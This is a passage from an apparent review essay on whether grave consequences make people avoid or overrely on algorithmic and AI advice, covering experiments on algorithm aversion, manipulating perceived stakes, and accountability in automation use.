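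Even that experiment would use imaginary patients and untrained reviewers. Holbrook and colleagues call for studies of soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff, who might recognise a bad recommendation that a student would accept. Training could make a hard task easy and so reverse the effect of the stakes. But experts also know what happens to people after a mistake, and they may have to justify overruling the machine.

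## Whether people choose an algorithm at all when the consequences are grave

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided that participants would get an AI's advice. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to make that decision first. A hospital chooses whether to buy software that reads scans, and a patient may be able to ask for a doctor instead. People making these choices haven't seen a recommendation they could check for mistakes, so they can only compare their beliefs about the algorithm with their beliefs about the human alternative.

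Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm forecast better. Other researchers have since used the term more loosely, for almost any dislike of algorithms. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) uses it in the strict sense, in which people reject an algorithm despite knowing that it is more likely to succeed.

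### Six services with the same odds

The participants were 143 students at a German university, who imagined running a business that offers a service to customers. Each student read about one of six services and decided whether an algorithm or human experts should carry it out. For every service, the instructions gave the algorithm a 70% chance of success and the experts a 60% chance. Students received €2 for coming and another €4 if the service succeeded. Success was decided by drawing a card from a pack with the same odds, so the service a student read about did not affect their chance of earning the €4.

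Before choosing, students rated how serious the situation was, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Human alternative | Average gravity | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | Doctors | 9.42 | Grave |
| Driving passengers | Drivers | 8.88 | Grave |
| Assessing criminal case files | Legal specialists | 8.68 | Grave |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | Chefs | 7.87 | Minor |
| Matching people for dates | Staff trained in psychology | 6.33 | Minor |
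| Forecasting the weather | Meteorologists | 5.52 | Minor |

In the grave group, 35 of 71 students (49.3%) chose the human experts over the algorithm, compared with 21 of 72 (29.2%) in the minor group (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues had expected students to think harder about grave decisions and therefore to choose the algorithm, which had the better odds, more often.

### What a refusal costs

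The expected loss from refusing the algorithm is the difference in success rates multiplied by the value of a success:

(0.70 − 0.60) × €4 = €0.40

Forty cents is a small amount, and some students may have knowingly given it up because they disliked machines. The loss would be much larger in the situations they were imagining. Suppose that a failure costs €100 in a minor service and €100,000 in a grave one. Each refusal then costs an average of €10 in the minor service and €10,000 in the grave one. Multiplying by the shares of students who refused gives an average loss per decision of about €3 in the minor service and €4,900 in the grave one. If students had refused the algorithm only as often in grave services as in minor ones, the loss in the grave service would be about €2,900. Filiz and colleagues call this pattern the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people turn down the better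 option most often where doing so does the most damage.

This calculation assumes that a failure is equally bad whoever causes it, but some people may think it worse for a passenger to die because of a machine's mistake than because of a driver's. The algorithm fails in 30% of cases and the experts in 40%, so choosing the experts minimises expected harm only if an algorithm's failure is at least a third worse than a human's (0.40/0.30 = 1.33). Some people may believe it is, though the experiment did not measure this. Refusing the algorithm still lowered the student's own expected pay, because that belief could not change the cards in the pack.

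### Gravity and what comes with it

Reading an MRI scan and choosing a recipe differ in many ways besides their stakes. For example, most people have chosen a recipe, but few have looked at a scan. People may also think a machine should not judge guilt and punishment in a criminal case. Students may also have doubted the 70% figure for self-driving cars but accepted it for weather forecasts, which already depend heavily on computers.

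Filiz and colleagues tried to deal with this by regrouping the services. There are ten ways to divide six services into two groups of three, and the division by gravity produced the largest difference in students' choices. Students' choices showed almost no difference between the groups when the services were divided by how familiar the task was, or by how much it needed human skills such as empathy. However, if choices varied between services for reasons unrelated to gravity, the division by gravity would still have had a one in ten chance of producing the largest difference. The division by how widely people already use algorithms for the task also came close to significance (p = 0.056), so six services are too few to separate that explanation from gravity.

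The researchers also compared each student's choice with that student's own gravity rating. Each extra point of gravity went with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the share choosing the algorithm (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3). They argue that this result holds regardless of the service, but students who gave high ratings were more likely to have read about scans or criminal cases, so other differences between the services could still affect it. The slope also seems too shallow to explain the whole gap between the two groups. Their average gravity ratings differed by about 2.5 points, which would predict a gap of about 10 percentage points, but the observed gap was 20. Imprecise ratings may have flattened the slope, but something other than gravity could also account for part of the gap.

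*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People tended to rely on algorithms for tasks that had less serious consequences, that they had experience with, and that seemed objective, meaning that the answer depends on measurable facts rather than opinion or intuition. In one experiment, people saw online advertisements for advice from either an algorithm or a person. For financial advice, 1.6% clicked on the algorithm's advertisement and 1.8% on the human adviser's. For dating advice, 0.5% clicked on the algorithm's and 2.1% on the human's.

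People avoided the algorithm more for dating than for finance, probably because choosing a partner seems more subjective. Losing one's savings is worse than having a dull evening, so consequences do not seem to have mattered most. Castelo and colleagues also made matching romantic partners seem more objective by telling people that quantitative analysis helps with it, and people became more willing to use an algorithm for it. They are more cautious about the role of consequences, saying only that consumers "seem to be less willing" to rely on algorithms when the stakes are higher.

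### One company with more or less to lose

A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the consequences. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at the same university and reported it in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (listed on the journal's website as *When it really matters*). They asked 150 students to imagine working in the management of a large company that needed outside advice on a complicated decision. An experienced management consultant succeeded with such decisions in 60 out of 100 cases, and a specialised computer program in 70. Students earned €1 if the decision succeeded, so choosing the consultant cost them an average of 10 cents.

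Half of the students read that the decision was not very important and that turnover and profit would change only minimally. The other half read that success would improve profits significantly, while failure would reduce them dramatically and threaten the company's existence. Everything else, including the pay, was the same. All students had to answer a question about the consequences of failure before they chose, so they probably noticed those consequences.

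| Students | Chose the consultant, minor consequences | Chose the consultant, serious consequences | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) | 0.056 |
| 99 in the business faculty | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 17 of 47 (36.2%) | 0.008 |
| 51 others | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) | Not reported |

The overall difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 27. Since Filiz and colleagues had predicted the direction this time, a one-sided test would be defensible, and it would give a p-value of about 0.03. They rely mainly on the result for business students, who they suggest may be more familiar with decisions like this. But subtracting the business students from the total shows that the other 51 participants chose the consultant slightly less often when the consequences were serious. That reversal could easily be chance, but it's a reason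 not to put much weight on the striking result for business students alone.

The experiment removes the differences between scans, recipes and criminal cases, and the effect is still in the same direction, so those differences are less likely to explain all of the 2023 result. It doesn't show what people would do with a patient's life at stake, because the only harm in the story was financial. In the serious version, failure could destroy the company but success would only improve its profits, so people may have been reacting to the threat of loss rather than the size of the consequences. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub* (2024), a working paper from the same university, reports that people became less willing to use a demonstrably better algorithm when the decision carried a risk of loss.

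Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova varied how much an algorithm's error would hurt the person affected, such as someone wrongly denied a loan, and found no effect on people's aversion, as Filiz and colleagues mention in their 2023 article. However, Renier's participants didn't know that the algorithm was the better option and earned nothing for choosing well, so this result doesn't directly contradict that of Filiz and colleagues.

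### Stakes in the meta-analyses

Meta-analyses combine many experiments, so they can compare a much wider range of tasks than one laboratory can, but no recent one directly tests whether the severity of the consequences affects people's willingness to choose an algorithm. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of people's preferences between AI and humans, tested whether the results varied with the unemployment rate and internet use in the participants' country, but not with how serious the decision was.

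*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from about 119,000 people and found a small average preference for humans over AI (d = −0.15). Acceptance of AI was 0.20 standard deviations lower for tasks that involved moral judgment, such as court decisions and hiring. When the outcome affected people other than the user, acceptance was only 0.06 lower, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.59). This suggests that the moral content of criminal cases may have put off some students in the 2023 experiment more than the gravity of a mistake did. The paper cites Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), who found that people object to algorithms making moral trade-offs because they expect an algorithm to consider only the consequences.

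The gravity of the consequences could still matter, though. Li and colleagues recorded whether a decision affected others, but not how badly. Only 33 of their 287 results came from tasks that did affect others, which leaves a wide range of possible effects, from about 0.28 standard deviations lower to 0.16 higher.

Li and colleagues also found that acceptance of AI was 0.36 standard deviations higher in studies that paid participants extra for performing well. So a personal stake may make people more willing to use an algorithm, while the thought of grave harm to others makes them less willing. Filiz and colleagues increased only the imagined stake, and kept the personal one at €4 or €1 throughout. The finding by Li and colleagues is suggestive at best, because the studies they compared differ in many other ways.

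Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, found that different kinds of risk in customer service had different effects. Customers generally rated automated agents as less competent than human ones. This gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06 on a standardised scale when the result could fall short of what the customer expected, as with financial advice. It grew from 0.14 to 0.42 when bystanders were present and the customer could lose face. These figures measure perceived competence rather than choice, and a customer who thinks a machine is competent can still ask for a person.

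People's preference for human advice seems to depend on whether they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people who had to act on advice strongly preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated it saw AI advice as equally valid. The summary also describes people as more receptive to AI in "distant or low-stakes contexts", which agrees with Filiz and colleagues but doesn't separate stakes from distance.

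### Turning down an adviser and rejecting an answer

In these experiments, greater consequences led people to mistakenly avoid a better algorithm. Greater consequences also helped crowd workers reject bad advice when they saw wrong labels on easy pictures. The results are compatible because turning down an adviser amounts to overriding it in every future disagreement, whether or not it is right.

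Suppose the algorithm and the experts each judge the same 100 cases with the success rates the students saw, and make their errors independently.

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 42 | 28 |
| Algorithm wrong | 18 | 12 |

Someone who refuses the algorithm in advance avoids its mistakes in 18 cases but gives up its right answers in 28, for a net loss of 10. If their errors weren't independent, the numbers in the table would change but the net loss would still be 10. A reviewer who sees each recommendation can try to reject only the 18. If she did this perfectly, 88 of the 100 decisions would be right, more than she or the algorithm could achieve alone. The crowd workers had the easiest version of this job because they could label every picture correctly themselves, so all their disagreements with the AI were cases where it was wrong and they were right (the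 bottom-left cell).

The two results may have the same cause. If grave consequences make people more suspicious of machines, they will reject more wrong labels and turn down more good algorithms. A stronger wish to be right doesn't explain both as easily. In the earlier model of a disagreement, higher stakes make people favour whichever source is more likely to be right. The stated success rates favoured the algorithm, yet fewer students chose it when the story was grave. Perhaps they didn't believe those rates for a life-or-death task, or thought a machine's failure was worse than a person's.

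Expected blame could produce that second belief. A manager whose company fails after she followed a respected consultant can say she took the best advice available, but if she followed a computer program, people may ask why she left the decision to a machine. If she expects to be blamed over a third more for a program's failure than for a consultant's, choosing the consultant protects her better, and the benefit grows with the stakes. Once the program is in use, fear of blame may have the opposite effect, because people can also blame a reviewer for wrongly overriding it. An organisation could then see managers refuse good systems for its gravest decisions, and reviewers defer too much to the systems it does buy. Nobody was going to blame the students, so their choices can't show whether this happens.

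## Making participants believe a decision matters, and measuring whether they do

The students who chose between a consultant and a computer program knew that no company would fail because of their choice. To study perceived impact, an experimenter has to convince participants that their answers will affect someone outside the study, and then find out who believed it. People may disbelieve the claim, forget it, or guess what the experiment is testing.

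### Telling workers what their labels are for

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 online workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. One group learned that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers. Another group marked "objects of interest" for no stated reason, and the rest did the same after a warning that nobody would record their work. None of them knew that they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to wonder what it was testing. To make the purpose hard to forget, the researchers had the tumour group hear words such as "tumor" and "cells" 16 times before labelling anything, and put mentions of tumour cells in eight places on the screen.

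Afterwards, workers rated how meaningful the task was. The average was 4.37 out of 5 in the tumour group and 3.54 in the group given no purpose. The tumour group also labelled more images, but was not detectably more accurate. Workers who thought their labels would be thrown away rated the task about as meaningful (3.44) as the group given no purpose did, but they were less accurate. The share of cells they found was about 7 percentage points lower on a strict measure. Judging by the ratings alone would therefore have given the wrong answer about which message changed how carefully people worked.

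People may invent a purpose for a task when nobody gives them one. One worker who wasn't told the purpose of his task wrote that he had assumed the objects were cells. In an advice experiment, a control group that sees X-rays without explanation may assume the task is for a hospital, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

The ratings also came only from people who finished. Chandler and Kapelner would have preferred to ask for them straight after the instructions, but that would have made the task look less like an ordinary job. By the end, 19% of the tumour group and 28% of the group with the warning had left without completing a single image. The workers who minded pointless work most had probably left, which would make the remaining ratings look better. Dropout can also hide effects on behaviour. If careless workers are quicker to abandon a job that seems useless, those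 who stay will be unusually careful, and the study will underestimate how much seeming useless harms the quality of the work.

A story about purpose can also hint at which answer the experimenter wants. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. In *The Effects of Autonomy and Task meaning in Algorithmic Management of Crowdwork* (Toyoda, Lucas and Gratch, 2020), 555 workers counted healthy and infected cells in blood images. Some read that malaria kills a million people a year, most of them small children, while others were told only to count "target objects". Each image scored +1 if the worker reported too many infected cells, −1 for too few and 0 for the exact number. The average score was 0.125 with the malaria story and 0.054 without it (p = 0.001). The story made workers report more infected cells, but it didn't make their counts more accurate overall.

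In experiments on AI advice, a story about high stakes can change measured overreliance without changing participants' attitude to the AI. Suppose a story about a deadly disease only makes participants readier to diagnose illness, so they become 10 percentage points more likely to accept a false alarm and 10 points less likely to accept a wrong "healthy" diagnosis. If the AI makes nine false alarms and three wrong "healthy" diagnoses, overreliance rises by (9 × 10 − 3 × 10)/12 = 5 points. With three false alarms and nine wrong "healthy" diagnoses, it falls by 5 points. Experimenters can guard against this by including equal numbers of both errors and reporting overreliance separately for each.

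A more basic problem with claiming that answers matter is that researchers can score an answer only if they already know the right one. A worker who realises this may conclude that nobody needs hers. Toyoda and colleagues faced this problem because their software gave workers feedback by comparing their counts with an expert's. They told workers that the comparison was with other workers' counts, so that the workers wouldn't feel their answers were irrelevant. An experimenter could avoid this pretence by hiding a few test images among many unlabelled ones that somebody really needs labelled.

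### Saying that a real case depends on the answer

Each answer carries more weight in a court case than in a medical dataset, because a single witness can help convict someone. In *Consequentiality and Eyewitness Person Identification*, Foster, Libkuman and colleagues (1994) showed students a film of a simulated bank robbery. They told half the students that the film was genuine security footage, that no witness could identify the man under arrest, and that "what you do may, ultimately, affect real lives". The students then looked at six photographs and either picked one as the robber or marked "not present".

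Among the 353 students in the analysis, the story had no overall effect on how often they picked somebody or how often they were right. It did change how men responded to instructions hinting that the robber was in the line-up. They were less swayed by the hint when he was there and more swayed when he wasn't. Women showed neither pattern. That result is shaky because the line-up without the robber included a man looking away from the camera, who received 87% of the choices.

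Students may have disbelieved the story, or they may have believed it and behaved the same. Foster and colleagues report no question about belief that could show which. They speculate that the men were more gullible than the women, which such a question could have tested. The story's timing may also have weakened its effect. Students heard it after watching the film, so it could make them search their memories harder or choose more cautiously, but not watch more closely.

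Some earlier experiments that Foster and colleagues review staged crimes instead. Leippe, Wells and Ostrom staged a theft, and witnesses identified the thief more accurately when he took a calculator worth over $45 than when he took cigarettes worth about $1.49. Malpass, Devine and Bergen staged vandalism. When the culprit seemed likely to face a severe punishment, 83% of witnesses tried to identify him, compared with 26% when the punishment seemed trivial. These witnesses had just seen the crime, so they didn't need to be convinced that it happened, whereas online experimenters usually have only a paragraph of text to convince participants.

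### Real and imagined victims

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn and colleagues, 2018) compared what people do in a moral dilemma with what people say they would do. In the experiment, 192 students each stood in front of two cages wired to an electroshock machine. They were told that five mice would get a painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. The machine never delivered shocks. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

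In a commentary on this experiment, Colman and colleagues (2019) cite their earlier work, in which decisions had real consequences. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal.

| Decision | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse instead of five | 66% | 84% |
| Take one child's meal to save five, British participants | 91% | 80% |
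| Take one child's meal to save five, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Answers about imagined choices underestimated how often people acted in the mouse experiment and overestimated it in the meal experiment. The two experiments differ in the kind of harm and victim, and Bostyn and colleagues filled the real-choice group first instead of assigning students at random. Still, no fixed correction seems to let us predict what reviewers do with real patients from answers about imagined ones.

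Imagined choices may nevertheless predict who will act. In the mouse experiment, students' answers to standard moral dilemmas did not predict what they did at the cages. The later *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports a moderate link between hypothetical and real choices among 794 participants, who decided whether to give a real, painful shock to two of the researchers' confederates or to a third. Each participant made this decision twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to share out the pain. So experimenters can't treat repeated decisions with real consequences as independent, because someone who has just hurt a person may decide the next case with that in mind.

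The mouse experiment also shows how hard it is to interpret a measure of belief. Bostyn and colleagues asked students how certain they had been that no shock would come. The average was 55%, though only 12 of 198 said they had been completely certain. Most students had also felt very uncomfortable, and the researchers concluded that most, if not all, had found the set-up convincing. Colman and colleagues were not persuaded, and doubt that discomfort is good evidence of belief. The students gave their answers during a debriefing in which an experimenter told them the mice were safe, so hindsight may have raised the average.

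In the earlier model of following and overriding advice, S was what a person gains by being right. For someone unsure whether her answer has any effect, a better definition would be

S = chance that the answer has consequences × size of the consequences

A student who was 55% sure that the mice were safe faced less than half the stake the experimenters intended. The formula also suggests asking participants separately how bad the outcome would be and how likely they think it is to be real, because a participant can consider an illness terrible and be quite sure that nobody has it.

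### The cost of deceiving people, and an alternative

Colman and colleagues cite evidence that people who learn they have been deceived in an experiment stay suspicious for months. Crowd workers often take part in many studies, so deception by one team may make them less likely to believe another team that is telling the truth. Experimental economists have banned deception since the 1990s, partly for this reason.

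Johnson told participants that their bonus would shrink if they made too many mistakes, but then paid everyone the full £4.50, explained the deception and asked again for their consent. Even this considerate deception taught participants that a stated bonus rule can be untrue. Chandler and Kapelner's warning that labels would be discarded was also untrue, because they had to record them to measure the labels' accuracy. An honest warning would be that nobody outside the study will use the answers.

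The meals experiment used real consequences. According to *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, participants saw photographs and short biographies of some of the children, and learned that a donation to the orphanage would depend on their decisions. A labelling experiment could do something similar by giving a charity a few pence for every right answer. No ethics board would let untrained workers decide a patient's diagnosis, so experimenters can study only modest stakes without deceiving participants.

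### Johnson's groups gave the same rating but behaved differently

After the diagnosis task, Johnson asked participants to rate its importance on a five-point scale. The median was 5 in both groups, and the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). Yet the raised-stakes group had spent longer on each image and followed more wrong advice.

The scale may have been too short. At least half of each group gave the highest rating, 5, and nobody in the low-stakes group went below 4. Someone who found the task fairly important and someone who considered it a matter of life and death could both have answered 5. Toyoda's effort ratings had the same problem. They averaged 6.36 out of 7, with no significant difference between groups. But among workers whose software offered support rather than supervision, those who knew about malaria spent 57 seconds on each image and the others spent 49.

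The manipulation may also have failed. The low-stakes participants were also diagnosing a disease for a bonus, and may have seen no reason to rate that as unimportant. Others may have given a high rating because they thought the research was worthwhile, not because they were thinking about the sick creatures. The lowest rating, a 2, came from the raised-stakes group, so the deadly disease did not convince at least one participant that the task was important. If the two groups felt the same about the stakes, the borderline difference in overreliance came from chance or from something other than perceived importance.

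The bonus rules may instead have changed behaviour without changing how important the task seemed. With 40 images, the low-stakes bonus fell from £1.50 for 30 right answers to nothing for 24, while the raised-stakes bonus fell from £4.50 for 36 to nothing for 30. If the bonus fell in equal steps, each right answer within those ranges was worth 25p in the low-stakes group and 75p in the raised-stakes group. Outside those ranges, one more right answer was worth nothing, so a raised-stakes participant who expected to get about 28 right had no financial reason to try harder on any single image, despite the larger bonus. Another might have found the 90% target so daunting that she relied on the AI. The illness story could also have made people more cautious without changing how important they rated the task.

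The scale was almost certainly too short, given how many people chose the top answer. The check could hardly have detected a successful manipulation, so it is nearly useless for deciding between the other two explanations. The extra time is better evidence that something in the raised-stakes version affected people, though it doesn't show whether that was the money, the target or the story.

A more informative check would ask participants how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that a wrong answer will affect anybody, and how bad that would be. Experimenters could also test whether participants will give something up, such as an unpaid minute to recheck a few images. But someone may recheck them because of a bonus, so this would measure perceived impact only if everyone were paid the same.

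### Why comparing people by their beliefs can mislead

Comparing participants who believe a message with those who don't can produce a difference even if belief has no effect. Liel and Zalmanson may have made this comparison.

In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, half are careful and half are careless. Careful workers follow 10% of wrong labels and careless workers follow 30%, whatever they believe about the stakes. Thirty of the 50 careful workers believe their work matters, compared with 10 of the 50 careless workers.

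| Workers | Careful | Careless | Wrong labels followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who believe the labels matter | 30 | 10 | 15% |
| 60 who don't | 20 | 40 | 23% |

Participants who believe that the decision matters follow wrong labels 8 percentage points less often than those who don't, but convincing the rest would not change how often they follow wrong labels. The gap therefore comes from other differences between the two groups. A personality questionnaire could help to correct for these differences, but only for the traits that it measures well.

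The timing of the question also creates problems. A worker asked after spending half an hour correcting an AI may decide that the job must have been important, in which case her behaviour caused her belief. Asking before the task avoids this, but the question may make her think about consequences or guess what the study is about.

Excluding people who didn't take the story seriously, as Holbrook and colleagues did in the online drone experiment, is no safer. When an experiment compares a grave story with a mild one, this could remove more people from the grave group. Those who remain might be more trusting than average, and trusting people may also accept more of an AI's mistakes. The grave story would then seem to increase overreliance because of who was left in the group.

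### Using a message that only some people believe

Random assignment helps with this problem because the experimenter controls who receives the message, even without controlling who believes it. Economists call a randomly assigned influence of this kind an instrumental variable.

Suppose that without any message, 40% of workers believe their labels matter, and they follow wrong labels 20% of the time on average. Among workers who receive a message about how a hospital will use the labels, 60% believe and the rate of following falls to 18%. The effect looks tiny. But the message changed the beliefs of only 20 people in every 100. Another 40 would have believed anyway, and the remaining 40 stayed unconvinced. If the message affected behaviour only by changing beliefs, the whole drop must have come from the 20 people it persuaded:

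effect on the persuaded = change in conformity ÷ change in belief = −2 ÷ 20 = −0.10

The persuaded workers followed wrong labels 10 percentage points less often than they otherwise would have. This result applies only to them. People who always believe their work matters, as many hospital staff presumably do, might respond more or less strongly.

The calculation assumes that the message affects behaviour only through belief, an assumption statisticians call the exclusion restriction. A message about a hospital could easily violate it, because workers might suspect that a hospital checks for sloppy labels and refuses to pay for them. If that worry lowers everyone's conformity by 1 point, belief accounts for only the other point, and its true effect on the persuaded is 5 points instead of 10. Dividing by 20% multiplies any effect that doesn't come through belief by five. Beliefs also vary in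 strength. If the message makes some workers more confident without changing their answer from "no" to "yes", their behaviour may change but they won't count as persuaded.

The calculation also assumes that the message makes nobody stop believing, but suspicious workers may well react badly to a heart-warming story. Suppose it persuades 25 people in 100 and makes 5 others stop believing, so that belief rises by 20 points overall. If the 25 become 10 points less likely to follow wrong labels, and the 5 become 30 points more likely, conformity falls by 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 point. The formula divides this by 0.20, the rise in belief, and gives a fall of 5 points, which is not the effect in either group.

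Participants who say what the experimenter wants to hear cause an error in the other direction. If they accounted for half of the apparent 20-point gain, the message persuaded only 10 in every 100 people, and the true effect on those 10 would be 20 points. Johnson's experiment is an extreme case, because both groups had the same median rating. If that reflected no change in belief at all, the formula would require dividing by zero and give no estimate.

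#### How many people it takes

Even if every assumption holds, a drop from 20% to 18% is hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual significance threshold, with one wrong label per worker, each group needs about

7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,000 people

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance threshold and the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Showing each worker ten wrong labels reduces the number of workers needed, because an average of ten answers varies less than a single answer. If workers' individual rates then have a standard deviation of 25 points, the number needed falls to about 2,450 per group.

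The four studies by Liel and Zalmanson included 1,445 workers in total. If an experiment split that many people into two groups, showed each person one wrong label and found the 2-point drop, the 95% interval would run from a 6-point fall to a 2-point rise. Dividing by 20% to estimate the effect among the persuaded would widen the interval to between a 30-point fall and a 10-point rise.

Money is better spent on a more convincing message than on a larger sample. If the message persuaded 40% of workers instead of 20%, the expected drop in conformity would double to 4 points, and the experiment would need only about a quarter as many people. If it persuaded everyone who received it, and nobody else believed the decision mattered, conformity would fall from 20% to 10%, and about 200 people per group would be enough even with one label each. Experimenters should test several messages on small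 groups, measuring only belief, before paying for the main study.

### A design that could answer the question

A better experiment would separate the factors that Johnson combined. Participants could diagnose the same computer-generated creatures with help from an AI while the experimenters varied five factors independently.

| What varies | Versions | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences outside the task | A charity's donation depends on right answers, or is fixed | Different people |
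| Participant's own pay | 2p or 20p per right answer, with no target | Different people |
| Illness in the story | Mild or deadly, openly fictional | Different people |
| Difficulty | Easy or hard images | Everyone sees both |
| Advice | Right, wrong or none | Everyone sees all three |

The donation would change perceived impact without lying to participants. Everyone would read about the same charity, so liking the charity couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Because pay has no target, each image would be worth the same to everyone at a given rate. The images without advice would show whether higher stakes make people better at the task itself, as payment with feedback did for Shaw and Nave's participants. The AI's errors should include equal numbers of false alarms and wrong "healthy" diagnoses, on both easy and hard images.

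The three factors that differ between people make eight groups, but the experiment doesn't need eight times as many participants, because everyone contributes to every comparison. Half of the participants are assigned the variable donation, half the higher pay and half the deadly disease. With the same spread of 25 points between individuals, about 800 people in total would usually be enough to detect a 5-point effect of any one factor.

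Just after the instructions, experimenters should ask a random fifth of participants to estimate the chance that their answers will change the donation, and how much they would mind if a mistake reduced it. The rest would go straight to the task. If the two groups then behaved differently, the experimenters would know that asking the questions had affected behavior. At the end, they could ask everyone what they thought the study was testing.

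In a sample of 800 participants, only 160 would be asked the belief question. If the donation rule persuaded 20 people in 100, the estimate of that figure would have a margin of error of about 15 points, making it too imprecise to divide by. A sample of 5,000 would reduce the margin to about 6 points and would also be large enough to detect a 2-point drop in conformity. At Johnson's base rate of £5 per person, it would cost £25,000 before bonuses and donations. A pilot study that found a more convincing donation rule could reduce the cost considerably.

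If the variable donation reduced overreliance on advice about easy images and increased it for hard ones, difficulty would help explain why earlier experiments disagree. If people rejected more of both the right and the wrong advice, the donation would just have made them more distrustful. If only the pay or the deadly disease changed their behaviour, researchers would have to stop treating the donation, the pay and the disease as the same kind of "high stakes".

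## Reviewers whose decisions have real consequences

Judges know that bail decisions matter, and freelancers know that a client may stop hiring them. If real consequences made people more independent, reviewers like these should follow wrong advice less often than paid participants in online experiments. Some do catch a system's mistakes, but others leave in place mistakes they could easily see, or override a system that is better at the task than they are.

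### Answering for mistakes in a simulated cockpit

Researchers first studied these questions with the automated aids that help pilots fly. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes two kinds of mistake such aids can cause. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the aid failed to report it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Commission errors are therefore a form of overreliance.

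Skitka's team gave 80 students a simplified flying task on a computer. The students steered with a joystick, watched several gauges and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond. These students knew the gauges were always right and the aid sometimes wasn't, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to report, while students without an aid missed only 0.18 of those. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

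These students took part for course credit, so little depended on their answers. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether people would make fewer such errors if they had to justify their performance afterwards. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who had to justify something narrower, such as how fast they responded, didn't improve in the same way. Similarly, a hospital that checks how many scans a radiologist reads per hour makes her accountable for speed, and she may accept the system's answers to save time.

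Accountability also seemed to help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated battle. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountable students may have relied less on the aid when it was poor. However, an even split would have put only 13 students in each of the four groups, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

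The results for professionals are less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated routes with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same link from experiments with students and commercial pilots.

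Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives at work, so being asked to justify their actions in a simulated flight may have added little to their sense of accountability. The link between feeling accountable and checking is weaker evidence than an experimental effect, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation. Wilkins noted that a researcher had been present as an authority figure in the earlier work, so participants may have been trying to please that person. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting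 data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources with the partner and achieved different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the study's measure of accountability. Johnson's experiment also found a change in behaviour without a change in the rating meant to explain it. Telling people that nobody is recording their answers also makes the task seem pointless, so the expected interview may not have caused the differences in behaviour.

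### When a client can see who relies on the AI

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested a different kind of accountability among people with paid work at stake. He hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort images for a data-labelling company. They earned $10 for about half an hour, and the company would invite 30% of them back to repeat the job for $20. A human resources specialist would score every worker, and workers could expect a better score to improve their chances of being invited back.

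Each worker saw 50 blurred images and chose one of 16 categories for each, such as "bear" or "bicycle". The worker then saw an AI's answer and, if it differed from her own, could switch to it. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. A third of them learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Both groups knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only who would be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same kind of help.

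| Outcome | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Time spent on the first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds |

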